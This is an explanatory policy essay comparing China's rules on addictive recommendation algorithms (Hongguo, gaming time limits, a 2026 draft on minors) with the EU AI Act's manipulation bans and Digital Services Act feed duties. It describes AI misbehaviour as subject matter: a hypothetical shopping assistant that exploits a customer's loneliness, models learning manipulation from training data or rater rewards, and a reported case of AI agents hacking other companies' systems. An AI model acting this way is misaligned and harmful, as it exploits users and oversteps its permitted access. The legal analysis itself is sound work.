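The campaign that four agencies opened in November 2024 against rigged trending lists and other abuses also targeted addiction. Its notice grouped addiction with "information cocoons" (信息茧房), feeds so closely matched to a person's past tastes that she sees little else. The agencies told platforms to vary what they recommend and forbade them to induce addiction by pushing highly similar content. Platforms could not force users to pick interest tags and had to offer proper "not interested" controls. Companies inspected themselves first, and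 then officials inspected them. The campaign was due to end in mid-February 2025.

"Highly similar content" is more concrete than anything in Article 8, because an inspector can count how many of the last hundred clips were about the same thing. But that count probably doesn't measure addiction. People put their phones down partly out of boredom, so a more varied feed might hold them longer. An information cocoon is a problem under the autonomy account, because it limits what a person gets to consider, and for anyone worried about public debate. A company can fix that without reducing compulsive use, which is a separate problem.

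The reported results were mostly disclosures, such as those by Douyin and Weibo, and new settings. The regulator said in 2025 that large platforms had added tools for checking how narrow a feed had become and for widening it. These changes help users who want to understand or adjust what they see, but they are not evidence that anyone spent less time scrolling.

### Hongguo

Hongguo (红果短剧) is a free short-drama app from ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok. It launched as a separate app in August 2023, seventeen months after Article 8 took effect, so the ban has applied to it from the start. Each episode lasts a few minutes and ends on a new twist, and the next starts automatically. The recommender keeps offering dramas on similar themes. Advertising funds the app, and producers get a share of the revenue.

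Until recently Hongguo also paid its viewers. They collected coins for checking in, watching and completing tasks, and exchanged the coins for cash.

The commentator 高恒说 (2026), in *红果开始给自己踩刹车了*, reports figures from the data company QuestMobile that put average use at about 151 minutes a day in the third quarter of 2026. That was the highest of any large Chinese app, ahead of about 134 minutes for Douyin and 98 for the messaging app WeChat. Another estimate, which 新周刊's *一刷起来至少两小时，全网戒不掉的红果怕“捧杀”* (2026) takes from the bank Nomura, was 125 minutes in July. Nomura's report also drew on QuestMobile data, according to Wang (2026), in *Who’s Afraid of “ByteDance Time”?*

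高恒说 describes the 151 minutes as an average over monthly users, but the other figures in the same article don't fit that. Hongguo had about 403 million monthly users in July and August, who used it for some 832 billion minutes a month, or about 67 minutes a day each. Dividing instead by the 177 million people who open the app on a typical day gives about 151 minutes. So a person who opens Hongguo on a given day will probably spend a long time there, but most of its monthly users don't open it every day.

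An average can't show how many of these people are in the nurse's position and how many are in the student's. Some users have posted screen-time records of more than ten hours in a day, which is hard to explain as relaxation on a day off, but nobody knows how common such use is.

On 21 October 2026, Hongguo announced that it would end its coin scheme. *撤金币、防沉迷，红果意欲何为？* (张先森, 2026) reports that new users would get no coins from 1 November and that the scheme would close for everyone by 31 December, with existing balances still redeemable. Two days later, Hongguo introduced reminders to rest and sleep, which *红果短剧上线防沉迷提醒机制* (第一财经, 2026) describes. After a certain amount of viewing, or late at night, a familiar drama character may appear in the feed, face the camera and tell the viewer to put the phone down, but the viewer can keep watching.

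An official applying Article 8 to the older version of Hongguo would have a fairly good argument about the coins. Paying people to watch is a very clear case of inducing them, whether or not they like the drama. But Article 8 covers algorithmic models, and the payment scheme might not be one. The recommender is certainly a model, but the official would have to show that it leads people into addiction and doesn't merely find dramas they enjoy. Article 8 contains no test for telling these apart.

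Without the coins, the case rests on the recommender, automatic play and the writing. A reminder changes none of these. A user who switched off personalisation under Article 17 could still watch eighty episodes of one drama in a row, because playing them in order requires no prediction about her. The producers write the twists, and 高恒说 argues that they will keep adding them as long as viewing time decides how well a drama does. Adding twists is the producer's effort term in the equation that splits engagement into value, bias, noise and effort. AI has also cut production costs from several thousand yuan a minute to several hundred, so many more dramas now compete on viewing time.

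The company also had commercial reasons to change. With hundreds of millions of users, it gained less from each yuan it spent on coins. The decision may still have been sincere, but these reasons make the end of the coins weak evidence that Article 8 works. Chinese regulators have meanwhile removed 68,000 short dramas in 2026 for breaking the rules, by 新周刊's count, but these removals don't change how the app selects the next drama to show.

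State media have made a similar complaint. Beijing Review's *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?* (2026) carries two commentaries from other Chinese outlets. In one, Pan Gaofeng of the *Xinmin Evening News* points out that platforms already have to offer an off switch for personalised recommendation and avoid addictive models, and says the problem is "the gap between rules on paper and products in practice". Pan asks whether autoplay could be off by default, whether the off switch could be on the first screen, and whether a teenager's restricted mode could start as soon as the app identifies the user. He also wants officials who examine algorithm filings to consider whether a design encourages excessive use. In the other, Jin Taiyan of the *People's Daily* opinion site credits Hongguo for its changes but asks for "unified, verifiable rules" across the industry and early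 warnings when an app has abnormally high user retention.

Most of these proposals concern features that an inspector can see. Checking whether autoplay is on by default, for example, takes a minute and requires no theory of addiction. However, companies can comply with rules about specific features and find other ways to keep people watching. That is presumably why a general ban like Article 8 exists, but it needs some specific rules beneath it to be of much use.

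The rules also leave a gap for older users. Article 19 requires companies to consider elderly people's needs in areas such as travel, medical care and shopping, and to guard against fraud. It doesn't mention addiction, so only Article 8 protects a retired man who lives alone and watches short dramas for six hours a day. 新周刊 counts about 41 million short-drama viewers over 50 and finds no systematic tools to protect the elderly.

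### Do limits on time work?

China has tried a much more precise rule for children who play online games. From November 2019, game companies had to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. A rule that sets a specific time limit and makes companies enforce it seems most likely to reduce use.

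The study by Zendle and colleagues is the largest test of the 2019 limits. They obtained anonymous records from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games and track play. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China, about 2.5 billion player profiles and over a million games, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after it. (There are more profiles than people in China because one person can have several.) The researchers counted a profile as playing heavily if it logged more than four hours a day on six days of a week. Before downloading the data, they decided that the smallest change they would treat as important was a doubling of the odds.

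The share of profiles that played heavily in a given week rose from an average of 0.77% before the limits to 0.88% afterwards, an increase in the odds by a factor of 1.14. Average playing time rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. To check whether a changing mix of players had hidden a decline, the researchers also followed 10,000 profiles that had played in all 22 weeks. Among these, the odds of heavy play were 1.25 times as high under the limits, once the model allowed for people's tendency to tire of a game. In a further check on the 2021 limits, heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59%.

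Zendle and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the limits didn't work, but they don't conclude that the limits backfired. The increase in heavy play was well below their threshold, and heavy play grew by more over the same weeks in countries with no such rule, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden. The limits may have failed because children borrowed adults' accounts, or moved from large companies that checked ages to small ones that didn't.

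A serious limitation of the study is that its records contain no ages. The limits applied only to minors, and Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share in the Unity data was similar, a rule that halved children's play would have lowered the overall average by about 3%. Whatever caused the average to rise by 7% could easily have hidden such a drop. Similarly, if minors made up about 6% of the heavy players, even a rule that stopped all of them would have changed the overall odds by only about 6%, far short of the threshold of a factor of two. The paper acknowledges that a fall among children could have gone together with a rise among adults. The result is good evidence that the limits did not reduce heavy gaming in the population as a whole, at least in games that use Unity, which come mostly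 from small companies, but it is much weaker evidence about children.

A later study, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025), did ask children about the 2021 limits. Its 2,715 respondents, whose average age was just under 11, reported playing for 60 minutes a day before the limits and 44 minutes after. The researchers put compliance at 93.6%.

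These numbers are encouraging but not entirely consistent. The limit of three hours in an ordinary week works out to about 26 minutes a day, so a daily average of 44 minutes is well over it. Zhou and colleagues note that the answers may include offline games, which the limits don't cover, and this might account for the difference. Children who know the rule may also give the answer they think adults want. Neither source settles the matter, because the survey relies on what children report and the Unity records don't include players' ages. The 2021 limits probably reduced children's gaming somewhat, but nobody has measured well by how much.

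What children do instead of gaming matters as much as whether they game less. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, a 2023 study of rural adolescents, found that they gamed less on smartphones after the limits but shifted towards short videos. An hour of short videos may be no better for a child's sleep than an hour of games. The strict rule on games may also have moved children to a product with a vaguer rule.

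### The 2026 draft on minors

In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed to extend strict rules to nearly everything minors do online. The draft would be a State Council regulation and so rank above the 2022 provisions. Its Article 8 would bar companies from setting up algorithmic models that induce "emotional dependence, addiction or excessive consumption" in minors. This adds emotional dependence to the 2022 wording and drops the condition about law and ethics. The draft still doesn't define addiction, although it would have schools tell parents when a pupil shows a tendency towards it.

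Article 4 bans some services for minors altogether, including those that induce addiction and those that offer "virtual relatives" or "virtual partners". The ban on companions requires no evidence that a particular child became dependent. Zheng Ning, a law scholar whom China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026) quotes, defends it on the ground that virtual intimacy can blur the line between real and artificial relationships, get in the way of a child's social life, and lead to addiction and careless spending. (Companion chatbots for adults come under separate rules.)

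Companies would have to use a "minor mode", a restricted version of the app, to offer children under 16 video, games, social media and AI services that may affect their thinking. Article 9 would require companies to switch users to this mode once they identify them as minors, one of the changes Pan asked for. Companies could identify minors through identity documents, face checks or patterns of behaviour. Phone makers would have to build in hard-to-bypass controls on hours and content.

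These measures respond to the weaknesses that Zendle and colleagues suspected in the gaming limits. A boy who borrows his grandfather's account passes a check on the account holder's age, but he may fail a face check, and the videos he watches may reveal that he is a child. The drawback is that a company can't identify children by their behaviour without also analysing how adults behave.

The draft's penalties are far heavier than those in the 2022 rules. A company that provides a banned service would lose its illegal earnings and, if they were at least a million yuan, pay a fine of one to ten times those earnings. In serious cases, officials could also close the app. These penalties apply to Article 4 but not to Article 8, for which the draft refers officials to existing laws. Officials would therefore have good reason to charge a company under Article 4 for offering an addictive service,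 rather than under Article 8 for its model.

Comments closed on 17 October 2026. The text gives 2026 as the year the rules take effect but leaves the day and month blank. It was still a draft in early December.

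## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI

Article 8 of the Chinese provisions bans models that lead users into addiction and leaves officials to decide what that means. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only when several conditions are all met, and a company can contest each one. The ban is in Article 5, the Act's list of forbidden practices, and has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation in general, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

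The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, publishes the adopted text online. Article 5(1)(a) has five conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
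4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) counts four conditions because it treats the distortion and the changed decision as one. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, does the same. All the conditions must hold at once, and a plausible causal link must run from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

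The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its guidelines two days after the ban took effect. It acknowledges on its website that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission at first approved only the content and put off formal adoption until the translations were ready. A reading list on deceptive design dates the guidelines to 29 July 2025.

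### From the 2021 proposal to the current text

The Commission's original proposal was much narrower. It covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm, as quoted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). If a company's ranking software had found a harmful technique by trial and error, the company could have argued that nobody intended it to do so.

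The paper objected that the draft conflicted with the common understanding of manipulation as hidden influence, which can exploit almost any kind of vulnerability. Apart from any vulnerabilities that subliminal techniques might expose, the draft listed only age and physical or mental disability.

The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) reproduces an April 2023 draft that is close to the final wording.

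| Article 5(1)(a) | Proposal, 2021 | Draft, April 2023 | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Same as 2023 |
| Intention | Required ("in order to") | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Effect on the decision | No separate test | Impaired ability to decide, and a decision not otherwise taken | Same as 2023 |
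| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |
| Probability of harm | Likely | Likely | Reasonably likely |

Only some of these changes widened the ban. Removing the need for intention certainly did, as did adding new techniques. But the tests about the decision gave authorities two more things to establish. The change to "significant" harm extended the ban to financial losses but excluded minor injuries. The word "reasonably" was added late. Algolia's *Article 5*, a searchable copy based on the provisional agreement between the EU institutions, still has "likely".

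Lawmakers have since amended Article 5 once, through a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It left points (a) and (b) unchanged and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

### How the Commission reads each condition

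Suppose a clothing retailer's app has a shopping assistant built on a language model. The assistant infers from the wording and timing of a customer's messages when she is lonely, and it waits for an evening when she is to offer her a 60-euro jacket. She doesn't know it does this. She buys the jacket, though she would have turned it down the next morning.

**The AI system.** The retailer meets this condition, and would still meet it if the app were free, if another company had built the assistant, or if the retailer were outside the EU but served customers inside it. The Act binds both providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. It exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, research and testing before a product reaches the market, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The ban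 still applies to manipulative systems released under an open-source licence. The Act would not cover a human shop assistant who noticed the same loneliness and used it in the same way.

The Act does not define subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that can influence people who are unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions. Its examples include flashing images too briefly to notice, masking sounds with other sounds, diverting someone's attention and altering their sense of time. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to scam someone. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or "objectively aim", to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting their biases,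 psychological weaknesses or circumstances.

The jacket offer fits the description of a purposefully manipulative technique. It also resembles one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, an advertising system that secretly detects consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

The ban can apply even if nobody told the retailer's assistant to look for lonely customers, because the Commission doesn't read "purposefully" as requiring that a person intended the manipulation. The ban can cover an AI system that picked up manipulative techniques from training data that contains many of them, or because human raters rewarded answers that manipulated them. But "merely incidental" behaviour doesn't count if the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm. Similarly, the Commission says made-up answers from chatbots may not be deceptive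 if the provider warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

Much therefore depends on whether the company checked. This rule is close to Klenk's definition of manipulation as indifference to one's methods, and closer still to the proposal that faults careless designers. It is sensible for software that learns, though the Court of Justice could decide that "purposefully" requires more.

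The technique need not be hidden either. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, extends the ban to cases where people are aware of an attempt to influence them but can't control or resist it. This avoids the objection that defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out plenty of manipulation that is visible. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) credits Klenk with counterexamples of this kind. Under the recital, the viewer who knows she should be asleep but watches one more clip isn't automatically outside the ban.

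For behaviour to count as distorted, the European Commission requires a substantial reduction in the person's ability to decide, not just a minor influence. An informed decision involves understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. The customer knows the jacket and its price but not why the offer came that evening. It is debatable whether this impairs her judgement substantially or only a little.

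To interpret the ban, the Commission borrows from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under that law, authorities need not prove that a practice changed anyone's behaviour, only that it was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, but the Court of Justice has accepted that such a consumer may have cognitive biases. The test isn't statistical, so authorities don't have to show that a particular share of customers was affected. Where an AI system tailors its influence to one person, authorities may consider that person rather than the average consumer.

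The same borrowing makes it easier to show that a technique led people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Suppose the retailer randomly assigned lonely customers to receive the offer that evening or the next morning, and 9 out of 100 bought the jacket in the evening, compared with 2 out of 100 in the morning. At least seven of every nine evening buyers would therefore have refused the same offer in the morning. The trial can't show whether a particular customer is among the seven, but on the Commission's reading it doesn't have to, because the technique is plainly capable of changing decisions.

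A company could challenge that reading because the Act's text applies "reasonably likely" to the harm, not the decision. This suggests that someone must actually have decided differently. The best reply is that the ban also covers systems with the *objective* of distorting behaviour. Those words would add very little if authorities had to wait for the system to succeed.

**Significant harm.** The case against the retailer almost certainly fails on this requirement. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the Commission wants authorities to weigh its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort are usually not significant enough. A customer who spent 60 euros and received a jacket has hardly suffered greater harm than that.

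Tens of thousands of small losses probably don't add up to a large enough one. The Commission counts the number of people affected as relevant, but it adds that the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant in each case". If the assistant made the evening offer to a million lonely people, the trial suggests that it would sell 70,000 more jackets than with the morning offer, for an extra 4.2 million euros, but each customer's loss would still be small.

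The assistant could use the same inference about the same lonely evening to sell a 6,000-euro loan at a ruinous interest rate instead of the jacket. The customer would know as little about the inference as before, but the retailer would now probably be in breach, provided that it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and did too little to prevent it.

Manipulative systems will probably fail to meet the significant harm condition more often than any other. There are no court decisions to confirm this, but the Commission expects "numerous cases" in which a system uses a manipulative technique but falls short of the threshold for significant harm.

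Under the EU ban, damage to public debate is not a separate kind of harm. The Commission says only that broader harm to society may compound harm to individuals. The social-order account therefore plays a much smaller part than in China's Article 14, where influencing public opinion may by itself be the offence.

### Lawful persuasion and personalised advertising

Several of the European Commission's examples distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as transparent and says it gives people relevant, accurate information and helps them evaluate it. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. A system that recommends things using "transparent algorithms" and the user's own preferences and controls is persuading, whereas one that steers the user with imperceptible images is manipulating.

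Consent can determine whether a technique counts as manipulative. For example, the Commission does not consider an app manipulative for using subliminal methods to teach a foreign language faster if users know about the methods and freely agree to them. Doctors may also use subliminal techniques in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation if they follow medical standards and obtain explicit consent.

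Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. Recital 29 protects "common and legitimate commercial practices", and the Commission accepts AI-tailored advertisements as long as they don't use forbidden techniques or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways. A shop may, for example, show running shoes to someone who has been reading about marathons. The retailer with the jacket, however, is using a forbidden technique and avoids the ban only because the harm is small.

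The Commission also gives companies credit for obeying other laws. A social network's personalised advertising is more likely to count as lawful persuasion if the network obtains free and informed consent before using data from outside its own service, as data protection law may require. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise says that following data protection and platform law can help show compliance with both bans. Such compliance is reasonable evidence of care, but it shouldn't count for too much, because a customer may validly agree to let a retailer analyse her messages and still be unable to tell which offers depend on her mood.

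The Commission also sets a rather demanding standard for persuasion. It expects the system's objectives and functioning to be explained, and it says that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. Few advertisements explain how they work and what they aim to do, and many don't serve both sides' interests. A typical video feed, whose influence is only partly open, seems to fall between the Commission's descriptions of persuasion and manipulation. Such a feed is lawful under Article 5(1)(a) unless it meets every condition of the ban, so the company doesn't have to prove that the feed's influence counts as persuasion.

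### Why loss of autonomy is not enough

The European Commission says the two bans are meant to protect "individual autonomy and well-being", and most of its explanation concerns autonomy. The Commission refers to human dignity and objects to systems that reduce people to tools for other people's ends. But neither ban covers a manipulative system that is unlikely to cause significant harm, however much autonomy it takes away.

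This is especially clear in the Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier lives and away from habits such as smoking. Users may feel some stress and discomfort as they quit, but the health benefits outweigh this, so the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm. Unlike the language app example, this one doesn't depend on consent. On the autonomy account, a chatbot that secretly changes what a smoker wants wrongs him even if he lives ten years longer as a result. The ban allows the chatbot, which fits the welfare account, on which it has helped him.

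Harm alone doesn't breach Article 5(1)(a) either. If an AI system openly recommends a risky investment, explains the odds correctly and doesn't try to exploit the customer's weaknesses, the customer may lose their savings without any breach. The ban therefore covers only conduct that uses improper methods of influence and causes, or is likely to cause, harm.

There are some good reasons for this. The Act is largely a product safety law, and authorities enforce it with the system they use for unsafe products, which is designed around harm. Breaches of Article 5 also carry the Act's heaviest fines, which the Commission gives as a reason to read the bans narrowly. A ban on every AI system that exploits a cognitive bias would presumably catch much of online retail. EU consumer law also protects people from misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm, and the jacket retailer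 may well be breaching it.

But consumer law is about commercial decisions, and the app that secretly hid posts about a lawful march against an incinerator sold its users nothing. Consumer law is therefore not an obvious remedy. Article 5(1)(a) would not apply either, because there was no significant harm. The EU's rules for large platforms might offer a remedy.

The 2026 amendment shows that an EU ban on an AI practice does not have to require significant harm. The new ban on sexual images, which appears later in the same article as the manipulation ban, depends on whether the person shown gave "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Nobody has to prove that the images caused her distress or made her lose a job. Consent to a picture is much easier to check than the independence of a decision, which may be why only the manipulation ban has a harm condition.

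### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Like Article 5(1)(a), Article 5(1)(b) applies to AI systems on the market or in use, but it concerns the person affected rather than the technique. It covers systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The exploitation must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely to result.

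The article doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, and it leaves out the words about impairing an informed decision. The European Commission explains that children and other vulnerable people already have less capacity to make such decisions and can't protect themselves as other adults might. An authority doesn't have to show that a seven-year-old would have weighed the options properly without the toy's influence.

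The Commission's example is in fact a toy. It keeps children playing by setting them riskier and riskier challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, in exchange for digital rewards and praise. Another example is a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, at the expense of sleep, exercise and schoolwork. Both would probably break China's rules for minors too. The difference is that a European authority would have to show likely significant harm, while China's Article 18 bars companies from leading minors into addiction and stops there. The Commission does soften the threshold for children, since harm that is minor for an adult may be significant for a child, and it recommends caution where the evidence is uncertain. (Chatbots that encourage emotional attachment raise further questions and have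 their own rules.)

The Commission's examples for older people include systems that exploit reduced cognitive capacity to sell them unnecessary insurance or deceptive investments. Its examples for disability include a mental health chatbot that steers people with intellectual impairments towards expensive medical products. An app that a blind person can't use doesn't count as exploitative just because it is inaccessible.

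"Specific social or economic situation" is the hardest of the three categories. It covers extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and it may cover temporary conditions such as unemployment, heavy debt or uncertain migration status. The Commission's main example is an algorithm that targets poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. Choosing customers by their brand of phone or how often they travel is not enough, even though both are related to income. A system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them. But the Commission says it should count as exploitation if the company knows about the unlawful discrimination and the serious harm likely to follow, and fails to correct it.

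Loneliness is not on this list because anyone may be lonely. If the customer with the jacket is solvent, healthy and forty, Article 5(1)(b) does not cover her. Only Article 5(1)(a) could protect her, and it has extra conditions. If she is deep in debt and the retailer offers her the loan because of her debt, the Commission thinks authorities should use Article 5(1)(b), since they should choose whichever ban matches the main feature of the exploitation.

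### What critics say the ban misses

Matija Franklin and co-authors argue that the ban leaves out important mechanisms of manipulation, such as gradual preference change. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites them for the view that lawmakers should prohibit more than subliminal techniques. The adopted text does so, but the objection about preference change is harder to answer.

A feed that performs better when its users are predictable could, over two years, turn a man with broad interests into one who watches little except angry videos about politics. It would never get him to act against his wishes, because his wishes would change along with the feed. It would be difficult to identify a "decision" that he would not otherwise have taken, or the moment when somebody impaired his ability to take it.

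The European Commission's interpretation of the ban covers slow influence in principle. The Commission includes the formation of opinions and beliefs in its account of impaired decision-making, counts harm that accumulates, and accepts that addiction-like behaviour may take time to appear. But an authority would still have to compare a user with the person they would have become on a different feed, and then show that the user or somebody else is significantly worse off. A long randomised trial could show how a feed changes users on average, but hardly anyone except the platform could run one.

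The meaning of "subliminal" is a separate problem. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), also by Franklin and co-authors, discusses a narrow definition, under which the person is unaware of the stimulus itself, and recommends a broader one, since people can be manipulated by a stimulus they see. The jacket offer isn't subliminal under the narrow definition, because the customer can read it, but it may be under the broader one, because she doesn't know how it influences her.

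The Commission's guidelines largely follow the broader approach. That makes sense for AI, which seldom needs hidden images to influence people, but it means nearly every feed could count as subliminal, because almost nobody knows how a recommender system affects a particular choice. The Commission prevents that result by insisting on the other conditions, which makes the requirement of significant harm even more important.

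*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) is sceptical for the opposite reason. It points out that people knowingly talk to chatbots in ordinary text, so subliminal influence would be difficult to prove in court, especially as researchers still doubt whether subliminal techniques work at all. This is a good argument against building a case on subliminal messages. An authority can avoid the problem by calling the technique manipulative or deceptive, which the 2021 proposal would not have allowed.

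A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the Act is likely to miss this because Article 5(1)(a) covers only manipulation that is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful. The paper is wrong about the first two conditions, since the adopted text also covers unintended effects and techniques that are not subliminal. The Commission also notes that, in consumer law, the Court of Justice has treated accurate information as misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The paper is more convincing about harm, because a chatbot that gives thousands of people a slightly one-sided account of a medical treatment may never harm any one of them enough for the ban to apply.

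Even under the Commission's lenient test, it is still hard to prove what someone would otherwise have done. In the jacket case, the evidence came from the retailer's own trial. If a company never runs a trial, or deletes the results, an authority has to rely on general research and guesswork. The Commission says that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but doesn't say in whose favour. It would be more useful to resolve the doubt against a company that can't explain its system.

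### Has anyone applied the ban?

No authority appears to have publicly applied either ban by early December 2026. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the Act, has had sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as an AI laboratory's own chatbot. The amendment also gave it sole responsibility for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms, which would include their feeds. There are exceptions, mainly for regulated products and parts of the public sector. National authorities handle most other cases, so the clothing retailer would answer to one of them if it had bought its model from someone else and wasn't a very large platform.

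The amendment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows the AI Office to inspect premises, demand access to AI systems and order companies to keep data. These powers could help a good deal in securing evidence such as the retailer's trial. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of the AI Office's cases can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months.

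第一财经 reported in August 2026 that the AI Office's enforcement now covers prohibited practices and that members of the public can also complain to the office through an online tool. National authorities were less prepared. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025.

The AI Office's first known inquiries have been about matters other than manipulation. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered a dispute about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Lawyers disagree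 about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

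## EU rules on feeds and systemic risk

To apply the AI Act's ban on manipulation, an authority has to connect a technique to a changed decision, and the decision to significant harm. The Commission has less to prove under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). It can act against a very large platform that didn't properly assess the risks of its feed, or that found risks and did too little about them. It doesn't have to show that the feed changed any particular user's decision.

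Article 25 of the Act bans manipulating users through the design of interfaces, but no article bans manipulation by recommender systems. Instead, companies must disclose how they rank content. Those that are large enough must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user and reduce the risks their systems create.

### Disclosure and choice

Article 27 applies to all online platforms that use recommender systems, except those run by small companies. A platform must set out the main parameters of its system in its terms and conditions, in plain language. These include the criteria that matter most and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must also let users switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to access from the feed.

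Article 27 doesn't require a company to publish its weights. A video app's operator could write that the app mainly considers how long someone is likely to watch, because watch time is a good sign of interest. Users still wouldn't know whether a like counts as much as two minutes of viewing or two hours. Like Article 16 of the Chinese provisions, Article 27 reveals more about the general method but does little to explain any one recommendation.

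Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. A feed of the most popular videos in the user's country would qualify. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population.

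This is similar to the option to turn off recommendations in Article 17 of the Chinese provisions, and it has the same weakness because the unprofiled feed doesn't have to be the default. The Chinese duty, however, applies to companies of any size.

### Four groups of risk

Articles 34 and 35 apply to the same very large services. At least once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact, a company must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of its service in the EU. These are large-scale dangers that come from the service's design, operation or use. The company must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how its recommender systems affect it. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as testing and changing an algorithm.

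Article 34 divides the risks into four groups, which fit different accounts of harm.

| Risks that companies must assess | Closest account of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of illegal content | Depends on which law the content breaks | Fraudulent investment videos (welfare), incitement to riot (social order) |
| Harm to fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy, free expression, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection | Mostly autonomy, partly welfare | A feed that secretly hides lawful political posts |
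| Harm to civic discourse, elections and public security | Social order | Bots that make a candidate look popular |
| Harm to public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence | Welfare | A feed that keeps children awake |

The wording covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, except for illegal content, so a company can't wait for damage to happen before acting. Consequences for well-being must be serious to count. One of the Act's recitals also mentions interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", which the Commission can cite in cases about compulsive use.

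The AI Act's ban does not cover the video app that hid posts about a lawful march, because nobody suffered significant harm. But if the app has 45 million users in the EU, it must assess its effects on free expression and civic discourse and reduce any damage. A smaller app would only have to disclose its main ranking criteria.

The duty to assess a function before launching it has already had some effect. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. It gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, much as Hongguo gave its viewers coins. The Commission opened a case because it suspected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction. By August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. The case did not require anyone to decide whether a reward scheme counts as an algorithmic model, a question that would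 be hard to settle under Article 8 of the Chinese provisions.

The system relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. In late 2025 the Commission and national regulators published their first overview of recurring risks, which drew on data from the platforms. They found "massive risks" but considered the platforms' management of them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms*. A few months later, the Commission's own investigation of TikTok produced much less favourable findings.

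### TikTok's addictive features

The Commission opened that investigation on 19 February 2024. On 6 February 2026, it issued a preliminary finding on addictive design, which the company can contest before any decision. PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* (2026) described this as the first time Brussels had directly targeted features such as infinite scroll for their effects on well-being.

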